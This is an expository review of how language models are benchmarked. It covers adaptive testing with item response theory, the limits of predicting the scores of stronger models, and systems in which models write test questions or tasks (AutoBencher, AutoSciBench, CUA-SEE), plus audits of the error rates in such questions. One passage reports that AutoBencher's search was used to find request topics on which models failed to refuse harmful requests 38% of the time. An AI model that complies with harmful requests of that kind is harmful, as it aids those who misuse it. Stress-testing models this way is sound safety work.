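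The adaptive tests changed as the models learned. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, one model received very easy items early in its training and harder ones later. Over the last 30% of another model's training, its percentage correct on HellaSwag did not rise consistently, but its estimated ability kept rising. When the researchers set the test to stop once it reached a given precision, it needed about 20 items at the start of training and more than 80 midway.

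Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items, whose answer keys are wrong. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled, and the test rarely chooses low-discrimination items because information depends on a². Using an existing check of MMLU's answer keys, the researchers counted an average of 0.01 mislabelled items in an adaptive test of 100 questions, against 0.75 in a random one.

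### Larger trials and a test in production

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar system, ATLAS, built from the results of more than 3,000 models. It uses a third item parameter for the chance that a weak model gets the answer right anyway, for instance by guessing. It also picks at random from the five most informative items, to avoid overusing a few items. Each test stops when it reaches a chosen standard error, but has at least 30 items and at most 500.

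On HellaSwag, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole item bank by 0.157 on average, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items. This comparison favours ATLAS somewhat, because the same response model produces both its estimates and the whole-bank estimates they are compared with. When Li and colleagues converted the abilities back into percentages correct, the average error was 2.0 percentage points for ATLAS and 2.4 for the random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, ATLAS was slightly less accurate than the random items, with an average error of 2.3 points against 2.1. Its main advantage there was a shorter test, with 48 items instead of 100.

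*DualEval* (2026) supports the role the formula gives to discrimination. The 10% of items with the most Fisher information ranked models almost as the full set did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.95. Choosing items by discrimination alone worked nearly as well, while matching difficulty alone was less reliable.

Both Fluid Benchmarking and ATLAS used openly available models, which were well behind the strongest systems of 2026. In *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, She and Lin (2026) studied a case closer to current commercial use, an agent at Meta that answers questions about data and has tens of thousands of users a month. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. They fitted response models to the earlier half of 574 past runs, then used the later half to test how well a partial test could predict the full pass rate.

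They first tried the simplest response model, which has one ability and gives every item the same discrimination. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Questions asked | Random | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| 50 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

For short tests, the adaptive method was worse than random sampling. Informative questions are not a representative sample of the benchmark, so the software has to use the response model to predict results on the remaining questions. A second version, with several abilities and a separate set of discriminations for each item, was better than random sampling at every test length. Its error was 2.0 points after 100 questions and 1.0 after 200.

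She and Lin nevertheless put a fixed subset of questions into use, because Meta's system runs questions in parallel and an adaptive test needs each answer before it can choose the next question. A fixed subset also lets developers see which questions a new version of the agent got wrong that the old one got right. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same trade-off for safety tests. A fixed subset is ready to use at once, but it is more likely to give some models uninformative questions.

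### What the method assumes

Adaptive testing needs a calibrated item bank, meaning items whose difficulty and discrimination are already known. Testers have to give every item to many test-takers to build one, so the method saves work only on models tested afterwards. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) points out that a new benchmark may not have such a bank, and that evaluators need to cover every item in some safety-critical tasks. For example, an evaluator who wants to know whether a model will help with any of 200 dangerous requests has to try all 200, because even a good estimate of its average caution can't rule out that it will help with one of them.

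Item parameters are estimates. According to *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026), treating them as exact makes the calculated information fall to almost nothing for a large share of items, especially when the testee is very weak or very strong. An item whose estimated difficulty is far from the testee's ability looks useless, even if the estimate is so uncertain that the item might suit the testee well. Averaging over the plausible difficulties largely avoids this problem. The two methods can rank items quite differently, with a correlation of −0.40 between their rankings for models at the 75th percentile of the ability range.

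The usual model also assumes that one main ability explains the answers. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this could be more reasonable for language models than for people, because the models all learn first by predicting internet text, which may dominate their performance on very different tests. But *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two underlying factors described public benchmark scores, and warned that future models might add a third.

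Assuming that a model has a single ability can hide a decline on one benchmark. Hofmann and colleagues first fitted one ability to all six benchmarks together. Amber-6.7B becomes less truthful as it is trained, and its TruthfulQA score falls. In the combined fit, however, its estimated ability on TruthfulQA rose, because the response model gave most weight to the items that followed the general upward trend. The researchers therefore fitted each benchmark separately. Adding more abilities within a benchmark did not consistently improve the fit, but it helped considerably with Meta's agent, so a tester has to check for each benchmark whether one ability is enough.

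Another assumption is that items are independent once ability is taken into account. Two questions about the same passage violate this assumption if a testee that misreads the passage gets both wrong. If a bank contains ten copies of one question and a testee always answers them alike, the ten answers provide only as much evidence as one, but the formula counts all ten. The calculated standard error is then too small by a factor of about three, so the test stops too early. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that common statistics for finding bad items assume that items are independent in this way, that they measure a single ability, and that the chance of success never falls as ability rises.

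Li and colleagues checked how well their response model fit the data and found an acceptable or good fit on all five of their benchmarks. They found a poor fit on all five for TinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that chooses a fixed subset of questions. TinyBenchmarks estimated up to 15 abilities using data from 395 models.

### New models that are stronger than the old ones

An item bank describes how past models answered, but developers most want to test better models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examined this problem by comparing 11 ways of predicting a full benchmark score from at most 50 items, on 19 benchmarks. When old and new models came from the same mix, nearly all the methods clearly beat the average score on a random sample. A leading method based on item response theory reduced the error by 30%, while taking random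 items and fitting a simple regression reduced it by 37%, so choosing items carefully seemed to matter little.

Most of the methods no longer beat the random sample when they learned from weaker models and predicted the scores of the strongest. The one exception uses a random sample to correct its own predictions, and its advantage was modest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that prediction fails for the strongest models, where evaluators need it most.

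Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found the same pattern even though they were proposing a new method of this kind. In one experiment, they learned from the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%, with a tenth of the items. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Old and new models alike | New models stronger |
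|---|---|---|
| Their own method | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Item response theory | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Random sample | 2.8 | 3.1 |

Item response theory lost its advantage, but its performance declined far less than that of Bowyer and colleagues' method, which was the most accurate in the easier setting. This may be because the response model has a definite shape, which lets it extrapolate to abilities above those in its data.

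These two studies tested fixed subsets. An adaptive test might do better because it can move on to harder items, but it still depends on the same kind of item parameters. The most direct evidence comes from ATLAS, which Li and colleagues calibrated on models released before May 2024 and tested on 322 later ones, using the science questions in ARC. The average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. The error in percentage correct rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. The loss of accuracy is moderate, but the later models were not necessarily much stronger than the earlier ones.

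A model that is too strong for the whole bank causes a more basic problem. Suppose the hardest items have a difficulty of 3 and a discrimination of 1.5. A model with an ability of 7 gets 99.75% of them right, and each answer provides only about 0.0055 units of information. Reaching a standard error of 0.3 would take around 2,000 such items. If the model makes no mistakes, its answers set no upper limit on its ability, and the final estimate depends largely on the bell curve that the testers assumed at the start.

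The bank may also contain items that no earlier model solved. They could still be useful for testing a stronger model, but Hofmann and colleagues explain that the response model assigns all of them practically the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a strong new model quickly reaches these items and has no basis for choosing among them. The researchers recommend regularly refitting the response model with results from new models. This helps with items that only some models solve. Once every new model solves every item, someone has to write harder ones.

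Old problems that models all get right may still provide some information about their abilities. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gave a language model pairs of transcripts, each with a correct solution, and had it judge which one showed greater ability. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how 16 newer models would do on harder problems. Their average squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as able as the average older one.

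Beating the simple assumption is a low standard, but the method failed to meet it in four of ten cases when the researchers repeated the exercise for earlier periods in mathematics and science. It also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and appeared in the data in early 2025. These models solved problems in a new way, so comparing their transcripts with older ones was misleading. The method also replaces a mechanical check of the answer with a machine judge's opinion of the working.

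### Selection and scoring

Adaptive selection improves the choice of questions, but it doesn't correct scoring errors. Testers fit the response model to a table of right and wrong marks, and they have to assume those marks are correct.

The method can avoid an isolated item with a wrong answer key. Strong models tend to give a different answer from the key, so success on the item doesn't rise with ability and its estimated discrimination is low. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found this pattern across 114 models and seven benchmarks. A language model, using the assessments of several others, classified the key as wrong for 95% of the 100 items with the lowest discrimination and 73% of the lowest 200.

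Some wrong answer keys can escape this filter. In the two-parameter model, the chance of success can only rise with ability. Land and Bikel explain that if strong language models consistently reject a key, the two-parameter model can fit their apparent failures only by assigning the item low discrimination or high difficulty. An item with a wrong key can therefore look like a very hard question, and an adaptive test might give it to the strongest models.

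Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a machine judge prefers long answers and some models consistently write more than others, the estimated ability will partly measure length. The items on which length makes the most difference will appear to discriminate well, so the adaptive test will choose them more often. Asking more questions would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate.

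The results of She and Lin have the same limitation. An automated grader marked every answer, and their error of 1.0 points is the difference between the adaptive test's estimate and the pass rate the same grader would have given on all 519 questions. If the grader had made that pass rate five points too high, an accurate adaptive test's estimate would also have been about five points too high.

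## Experiments in which machines write the questions

An adaptive test can only choose among existing items, but machines have helped write new ones for years. For *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The right answer was usually the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote 1,023 alternatives to each. The researchers trained simple classifiers to spot machine-written endings by their style, then repeatedly replaced the easily spotted endings with ones that fooled the classifiers, until the classifiers did little better than guess. Crowdworkers then removed endings that were nonsense or that they liked better than the real one. People got 88% of the finished questions right, and the best models of the time got under 60%.

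Google's BERT soon reached 86% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it still scored 75% when shown only the endings of the stories, so it was mostly recognising machine-written text. They built a new test with a better text generator and used BERT itself as the filter. BERT scored 47% on the new test, and people scored 96%. But filtering had also made some items hard for people, who at first got only 60% of the video questions right. Their accuracy rose to 94% after several rounds in which crowdworkers flagged wrong endings that sounded realistic. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people instead wrote the items, trying to defeat a model at judging whether one statement follows from another. The researchers trained a new model after each of three rounds.

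A tester that writes items without this help needs another way to find out how hard they are. It can predict an item's difficulty from the text, or have other systems try the item and count how many succeed.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (July 2026), Wang, Jiao and colleagues asked language models to label reading and writing questions from a college admission test as easy, medium or hard. They had 1,443 questions with known levels and used 217 of them for the main comparison. They scored the labels with a weighted kappa, which penalizes calling a hard question easy more than calling it medium.

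The best language model, GPT-4.1, got a kappa of 0.578 with the randomness in its output turned down and 0.447 at the default setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller model trained on labelled questions from the same test, got 0.625. With 217 questions, the difference between 0.578 and 0.625 could be due to chance.

More capable models did worse. GPT-5 scored 0.198 and labelled no questions hard. GPT-5.4 scored 0.197 and identified 3 of the 65 hard questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a "curse of knowledge", where a system that can do nearly everything easily can't identify what students struggle with.

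The models' labels still partly tracked which questions were harder. The rank correlation between GPT-5's labels and the true levels was 0.46, close to the 0.50 of GPT-4.1 at its default setting. Much of GPT-5's error therefore came from where it set the boundaries between levels. In a separate comparison on 1,338 questions, telling GPT-5 to respond as a weak student raised its kappa from 0.136 to 0.433.

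Discrimination seems harder to predict. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, June 2026) tested 42 models, each with four different prompts (168 combinations), on 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. Each question had a discrimination value from trials with students, here the correlation between getting the question right and the total score. The models saw the passage, the question, the options and the right answer, and had to estimate this value.

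Within a given level of English, the median rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was 0.012, which is practically zero. The highest correlation among the 168 combinations was 0.172, and picking the best of so many favours lucky results. Showing the models examples with known values taught them the usual range of values but did not improve their ranking of questions at the same level.

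The researchers then had the models answer the questions, treating each combination of model and prompt as a student. They estimated a question's discrimination from how closely success on it tracked success on the other questions at its level. This raised the correlation to 0.231, which is still weak but close to the 0.246 they got by predicting discrimination from the question's measured difficulty for real students. The estimates could help with a first screening, since reviewing the 20% of questions with the lowest estimates would catch 41% of those that discriminate poorly, about twice as many as reviewing the same number at random.

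Nearly all of this information came from real differences between models. Three of the prompts assigned the model the role of a student of low, medium or high proficiency, but the "high" students were on average only 0.56 percentage points more accurate than the "low" ones, so a tester can't easily replace a varied group of solvers with one model playing several parts.

Both studies used students as the standard, but what is hard for students may not be hard for language models. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, measured difficulty from the answers of 3,811 to 5,000 models. They gave two recent models ten example questions with their difficulties and asked them to predict the difficulty of others. On grade-school maths problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions accounted for 35% of the variation in difficulty and Claude Sonnet 5's for 4%. On logic puzzles,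 the figures were 14% and 4%. On Winogrande, a test of working out what a missing word refers to, Gemini's predictions were worse than assuming average difficulty for every question, and Claude's accounted for 8% of the variation.

### Measuring difficulty by letting solvers try

Cui and colleagues predicted difficulty better by combining the models' answers with written explanations. They repeatedly showed Gemini 3.1 Pro sets of easy and hard questions and asked what made the hard ones hard. They kept the explanations that best predicted difficulty on other questions, and had a language model check which explanations applied to each new question. A simple regression on these checks accounted for 37% of the variation in difficulty in maths, 58% in logic and 9% on Winogrande.

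They also tested whether the explanations described causes of difficulty. One explanation for hard maths problems was that the solver has to keep track of four or more kinds of thing. A language model added a fourth kind of clothing to a shopping problem that had three, and reduced a problem about four dogs to three dogs. A panel of 17 smaller models then tried the original and edited problems. Edits meant to make the maths problems harder lowered average accuracy from 45% to 30%, and edits meant to make them easier raised it from 26% to 58%. The effects on logic puzzles were similar.

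In maths, however, a wrong answer key was one of the explanations with the largest effect on difficulty. Only 1% of the problems had wrong keys, but they were 3.7 units harder than the rest on the ability scale. A program that looks for problems that solvers fail will therefore also collect problems with wrong keys.

In *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, Tomikawa and Uto (2025) used question-answering programs to train a model that writes questions. They built 77 programs of varying ability and had them answer nearly 88,000 reading questions. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers, using the simplest response model, in which every question has the same discrimination. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, to write a question for a given passage and a requested difficulty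 between −3 and 3. In a second stage, they trained it on pairs of questions about the same passage to prefer the one that matched the requested difficulty over one picked at random.

The 77 programs then tried the new questions. The average measured difficulties were:

| Requested difficulty | After first stage | After second stage | GPT-4.1 mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1.25 | −1.89 | −1.60 |
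| 0 | 0.03 | 0.32 | −1.71 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 2.18 | −1.29 |

GPT-4.1 mini, which was given three examples at each difficulty but no special training, wrote easy questions regardless of the difficulty requested. Increasing the number of examples to ten or thirty did not help. The model trained to write questions was close to the target difficulty on average, but individual questions still missed it by an average of 1.07, down from 1.41 after the first stage of training. If a question is meant to give a test-taker a 50% chance of answering correctly but is 1.07 too hard, that chance falls to 26%.

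The trained writer also wrote defective questions more often than teachers did. A machine judge found that 76% of its questions had exactly one right option, against 91% of the teachers' questions. Such defects also raise the measured difficulty, because solvers will often miss the stored answer if no option is right or if two are.

### AutoBencher

Tomikawa and Uto wrote questions about passages that they chose in advance. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, let a language model search for the topics as well. Their system scores the questions on a topic by three measures:

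- **Difficulty** is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model.
- **Separability** is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy of all the models.
- **Novelty** is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those that a regression predicts from their results on existing tests.

Suppose three models get 40%, 60% and 80% of the questions right. Difficulty is 1 minus the best accuracy, or 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The mean is 60%, so separability is (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) / 3, or about 0.13. If all three got everything wrong, difficulty would be 1 and separability 0. Novelty is near 0 if the models rank as existing tests predict, and higher if, for example, a usually strong model does badly. Random errors in the accuracies also lower the correlation with the predicted ranking, so a small or faulty set of questions can look novel without revealing a real weakness.

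The system looks for the topic with the highest value of

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

The factor of 10 is there because separability values are much smaller than the others. Topics must also be important enough. Factual topics need a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views, and the researchers judged the importance of mathematics topics by hand.

The search works as follows:

1. GPT-4, as the tester, proposes five topics, such as "important events in World War II".
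2. The system discards topics that are not important enough.
3. The tester writes about 50 questions with answers for each remaining topic.
4. One candidate model answers them, and the system records its accuracy on each topic.
5. The tester sees all the topics so far with their accuracies, and proposes five new ones that it expects to be harder.

After eight rounds, the system tests all the models on the topics it has collected, picks the topic with the highest total and writes a larger set of questions about it. Because the system chooses from up to 40 topics, the top score is likely to be partly luck, and the new questions are a useful check on it.

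A tester that writes questions from memory has trouble asking anything it could not answer itself, and it may record a wrong answer as the correct one. Li and colleagues therefore give it "privileged information", resources that the testee doesn't get. For history, economics and science, the tester sees relevant Wikipedia articles and takes its questions and answers from them. For mathematics, it writes a program along with each question and uses the program's output as the answer, while the testee must work without code. To test other languages, it writes the question in English, where models tend to reason better, and then has it translated.

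AutoBencher's method is a practical version of Hernández-Orallo's claim that a tester can be less able than the system it tests. The method seems to work, since ChatGPT got more than 97% on questions from LM-Examiner, an earlier system in which a model writes questions from memory, but only around 60% on AutoBencher's. However, the tester still has to interpret the article correctly or write a correct program, and the tested system can fail a question because the fact is obscure rather than because it reasons badly.

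Li and colleagues compared AutoBencher's questions with existing human-written tests on about the same subjects. They report average gains of 27 percentage points in novelty, 22 in difficulty and 1 in separability, and state that the improvements hold in every domain. Their own figures, with the human-written tests first, are:

| Domain | Novelty | Difficulty | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.103 → 0.440 | 0.031 → 0.042 |
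| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.056 → 0.321 | 0.011 → 0.026 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.400 → 0.475 | 0.020 → 0.031 |
| Multilingual | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.606 → 0.113 | 0.043 → 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.386 → 0.514 | 0.178 → 0.122 |
| Average of the first three | 0.13 → 0.40 | 0.19 → 0.41 | 0.021 → 0.033 |
| Average of all five | 0.18 → 0.52 | 0.31 → 0.37 | 0.057 → 0.054 |

Multilingual questions became much easier, and mathematics questions separated the models less. The headline gains match the averages for only history, economics and science. Over all five domains, difficulty rose by 6 points and separability fell slightly. The paper prints the multilingual difficulty and mathematics separability figures in bold, as if they were improvements, so they may be misprints. Even if they are, a 1-point gain in separability is small.

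Feedback from earlier rounds made the questions much harder. Without it, difficulty was 0.26 in history, 0.21 in economics and 0.14 in science, and the science questions were much easier than the human-written ones.

Some of the topics produced surprising rankings. Google's Gemini Pro ranked about 6th on the human-written economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. The small model OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd. Li and colleagues also used the search to find topics on which models fail to refuse harmful requests. The models failed to refuse 38% of the resulting requests, compared with 8% and 28% for two existing sets.

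A run costs about $15, so it is cheap to repeat the search whenever new models appear. Writing the questions accounts for about three quarters of the text that the models process.

### AutoSciBench

Questions with short factual answers no longer cover much of what AI systems do. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) uses language models to write tasks for scientific agents, which are models that run programs and analyse data files. The model writing a task therefore has to make the data as well as the question.

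The writer begins with a "concept", a short plan that names a scientific field, a type of data and the kinds of analysis required. It bases its concepts on existing tests and on methods from published papers. Next it writes a "recipe", which specifies the data, what information the question will include and how to compute the answer. In one example, the concept is to predict a crystal's structure from the sizes of its ions. The recipe is to choose a compound, put the ion sizes and the classification rules in two files, and ask for the structure without giving the formulas. The writer then produces the files, the question and the answer key.

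A solver then makes three separate attempts at the task. A machine judge reads the attempts and decides whether the task has a single answer that the data support. It labels the task easy if all valid attempts succeed, moderate if some do and hard if none do. Unless the task is both checkable and hard, the writer revises the recipe. After four unsuccessful revisions in a row, the writer changes the concept, and it stops after ten rounds. It also keeps notes on what worked to use in later concepts.

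One revision made a task harder for a good reason. The solver had to count molecules using the short genetic barcodes attached to them. In the original data, the answer was the number of different barcodes. The revised data included reading errors like those in real sequencing, so some barcodes were misread copies of others. In all three attempts, the solver counted the misread copies as extra molecules.

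Kim and colleagues made 50 tasks in each of three fields with Claude Opus 4.8, and another 50 in each with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each case the same model also played the solver and the judge. They then tested ten models. The table shows their average accuracy, and how far the models were from that average, which is AutoBencher's measure of separability in percentage points:

| Field | Author of tasks | Average accuracy | Separability |
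|---|---|---|---|
| Computational biology | People | 79.8% | 13.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.4% | 10.9 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.1% | 15.4 |
| Materials science | People | 95.7% | 1.2 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.2% | 15.0 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 12.5 |
| Clinical imaging | Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.1% | 6.3 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.5% | 8.9 |

The paper's summary reports falls in accuracy of 22.4 points in computational biology and 25.5 in materials science, but these figures are only for Claude's tasks. The falls for GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks were 5.7 and 18.1 points. The biology comparison is also uneven, because the scores on the human-written tasks come from a public leaderboard where some models ran at different settings. The paper gives no figure for clinical imaging because the researchers left out scores on the human-written test, which has open-ended answers that a language model grades.

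The gain in materials science matters because almost every model had scored close to full marks on the human-written test. In biology, Claude's tasks were much harder than the human-written ones but separated the models slightly less.

Using one model as the solver can also reverse the ranking. On the materials tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote, GPT-5.6 Sol beat it by 85.3% to 62.0%. On GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, Claude won by 88.0% to 74.7%. Each writer had kept revising its tasks until a copy of itself failed them, which made the finished tests especially hard for that model. The effect was weaker in the other two fields.

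Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the generated tasks, also provided the quality ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the generated tasks higher on average than the human-written ones in all three fields. But in materials science, the human-written tasks scored 4.76 for having a clear, checkable answer, compared with 3.49 for Claude's and 3.93 for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The generated tasks scored higher there on usefulness and on "fitness", which measures how far a task requires planning, tools and several steps of interpretation. Since the revisions push tasks toward those requirements, a high fitness rating mainly shows that the writer followed the system's instructions.

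These tasks cost far more than AutoBencher's questions. Claude's tasks cost $22 to $58 each, depending on the field, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $110 to $114. Most of the money went to building the tasks and running the solver's attempts.

### CUA-SEE

AutoSciBench needs a single short answer that a program can compare with the key. Many computer tasks end in a changed file or setting instead, so a harder task also needs a new checking program. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, November 2026) presents CUA-SEE, a system that revises both the task and its checking program. CUA-SEE tests agents that operate desktop software by clicking and typing, and it starts from OSWorld, an existing set of tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice.

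In each round, several agents attempt the current tasks. The system sets aside runs that failed for technical reasons, then sorts the tasks by whether the agents all passed, all failed or had mixed results. Language models then write new versions that are harder or use more of the software's features. Each new version must keep the core of the old task and be feasible within the step limit.

The system then breaks the new task into requirements and writes a check for each, based on the actual state of the software. It changes, removes or adds checks as needed and keeps the old ones that still apply. A separate agent produces a correct finished version of the task without seeing how the checks work. The checking program must reject the starting state and accept the finished one. Some requirements leave no trace that a program can read, and the system records these as gaps. In 400 runs by one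 agent, the checks gave the same verdict as people 84% of the time.

Three agents guided the revisions, and the researchers kept two others, Qwen and GPT-5.5, out of the loop. The average scores on 100 tasks were:

| Agent | Original tasks | Round 1 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 89.0 | 64.8 | 53.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 80.0 | 61.2 | 49.3 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 78.0 | 61.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 73.0 | 59.5 | 46.1 |
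| GPT-5.5 | 68.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Average | 77.6 | 60.6 | 47.5 |

From round 1 to round 4, the two agents outside the loop lost about as many points as the three in it, which suggests that the tasks were not just exploiting the weaknesses of those three. The tasks also covered 464 software operations in round 4, up from 127.

Part of the difficulty may come from the limit of 50 steps per task. Qwen used 47 steps on average in round 4, so many of its runs must have been close to the limit. The agents also differed less in the share of tasks they fully solved, which ranged from 68% to 89% on the original tasks but from 13% to 19% by round 4. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this narrowing, and point out that partial-credit scores still differ widely in particular programs.

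CUA-SEE has a second mode that looks for the limits of one agent. It rates each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of seven abilities, such as exact control or keeping track of many objects. If the agent passes, the next task demands more of the ability being tested, and if it fails, the next one demands less. If the result is unclear, for example because the agent ran out of steps, the system tries a simpler or cleaner version of the task. It chooses a slightly easier task with one clear source of difficulty over a harder task that the agent might fail for several reasons. In this mode, Gemini did well at exact control and at finding the right object on the screen, but had trouble with tasks that involved many objects.

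### Making models fail and measuring them

The three systems reward different things while they search:

| System | What the search rewards | What decides the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | Low accuracy for one model | Novelty, difficulty and separability across all models |
| AutoSciBench | Three failures out of three by one model, on a task with a checkable answer | The hardest version of each task |
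| CUA-SEE, shared test | Greater demands and more software features | Feasibility, checkability, difficulty and coverage |
| CUA-SEE, one agent | Results near the border between passing and failing | How clearly a task tests one ability |

Making models fail is the easiest of these aims and the least informative. A question that no model can answer has the highest possible difficulty on AutoBencher's measure, but it does not separate the models or show how far any of them is from succeeding. Separating a group of models requires questions that only some of them answer correctly, and finding one model's limit requires questions that it has about a 50% chance of answering correctly.

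Searching for questions that models fail can still be useful when they score nearly full marks, as in materials science, because harder questions bring their scores towards the middle of the scale. It becomes a problem when nothing stops the search from pushing scores lower still. AutoBencher considers separability in its final choice, but the tester has already spent eight rounds looking only for topics with low accuracy.

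AutoSciBench's target of three failures is also less strict than it seems. A solver with a 50% chance of success on every version of a task fails all three attempts at a given version 12.5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of ten versions is labeled "hard" is 74%. Some tasks labeled "hard" may therefore be well matched to the solver by accident. An evaluator who wanted well-matched tasks would aim for about half the attempts to succeed and run more than three.

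CUA-SEE's search for one agent's limit comes closest to adaptive testing, but it lacks a common scale because newly written tasks have no earlier answers to estimate their difficulty from. CUA-SEE rates tasks by features such as how many objects they involve, so agents may pass one task rated 4 more often than another. Placing tasks on a common scale would require many agents to attempt each one, which would offset some of the savings from having a machine write them.

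## Audits of machine-made questions: correctness, validity and variety

A search for questions that models fail also turns up questions with wrong answer keys, missing information or two defensible answers. Low discrimination can point to suspect questions, but a person or a program still has to check them.

### Error rates

Li and colleagues had crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk check AutoBencher's questions and answers. They found errors in 5% of the questions overall, with 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. The paper compares this with error rates of 1% to 5% in human-made datasets. The crowdworkers also rated the questions about as important as those in MMLU.

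Such a check could easily miss some flaws. The paper prints two randomly drawn questions about the Permian extinction, one of the topics on which Gemini Pro did surprisingly badly. One asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of shelled sea animals. The stored answer is that they suffered an extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event. That may be faithful to the Wikipedia article, but a model that correctly described the main event would be marked wrong. The other asks for a ratio of carbon isotopes "below normal", which hardly makes sense. Two questions can't show how common such flaws are, but they make the surprising ranking less convincing.

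A clinician found more errors in a different set of machine-made questions, described in *MeditronFO* (2026). The clinician checked 60 medical items meant for training a model rather than testing one, and found factual errors in 10% and ambiguity in 16.7%. With so few items, the true rates could plausibly be from 5% to 20% for factual errors and from 9% to 28% for ambiguity. Two language models checked the same items, and each found only three of the six factual errors.

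An error rate also depends on what the checkers look for. In *MisleadQA* (2026), which tests how models handle misleading context, 149 of 150 items passed a check by members of the research group. But the checkers assumed the source facts were correct and checked only whether the texts followed the intended design.

*HEART-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models make decisions that suit a given character, used a more demanding method. Three outside experts chose the best answer to each item without seeing the key. All three chose the keyed answer on 157 of 176 items, and two of the three did on the other 19. A fourth expert then compared the keyed answers to those 19 with the alternatives and approved them all. The pass rate is 89% if one expert's dissent is enough to fail an item, and 100% if it isn't.

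Questions written by experts do not necessarily have fewer flaws. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check two sets of research-level problems written by other physicists. They found flaws in 30 of the 50 problems in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of the 56 they reviewed in CritPt. One CritPt problem required an energy but did not specify which of two common spin conventions to use, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of four.

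| Questions | Written by | Checked by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher | GPT-4, with articles or code | Crowdworkers | 5% with errors |
| MeditronFO training items | Language models | A clinician | 10% with factual errors, 17% ambiguous |
| CritPt | Physicists | Physicists | 38% flawed |
| CMT-Benchmark | Physicists | Physicists | 60% flawed |

These figures don't show that GPT-4 writes better questions than physicists. The physics problems were far harder, and Ansari and colleagues counted a missing assumption as a flaw, and a crowdworker would probably not notice one. A low error rate can mean that the questions are good or that the check was lenient.

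### Why keeping only failed questions concentrates errors

Even a small error rate becomes a large one if the test maker keeps only the questions that a model fails. As an illustration, suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and that a model gives the wrong keyed answer 10% of the time. It then fails 45 of those 50 questions. The number of sound questions it fails depends on how able it is:

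| Accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions failed | Wrong keys among all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 190 | 19% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 49% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 83% |

In general, if w is the share of wrong keys, m the chance that the model matches a wrong key, and s its accuracy on sound questions, then

share of failures with wrong keys = w(1 − m) / (w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − s))

As the model improves, faulty questions make up a larger share of its failures, because it gets more of the sound questions right but still fails the faulty ones. If a test consisted of the questions that the 95% model failed, nearly half its answer keys would be wrong, and a perfect model would get only about half the marks. Checking the keys before filtering would help a lot. If only 1% were wrong at the start, 15% of the keys in the same model's filtered test would be wrong, instead of 49%.

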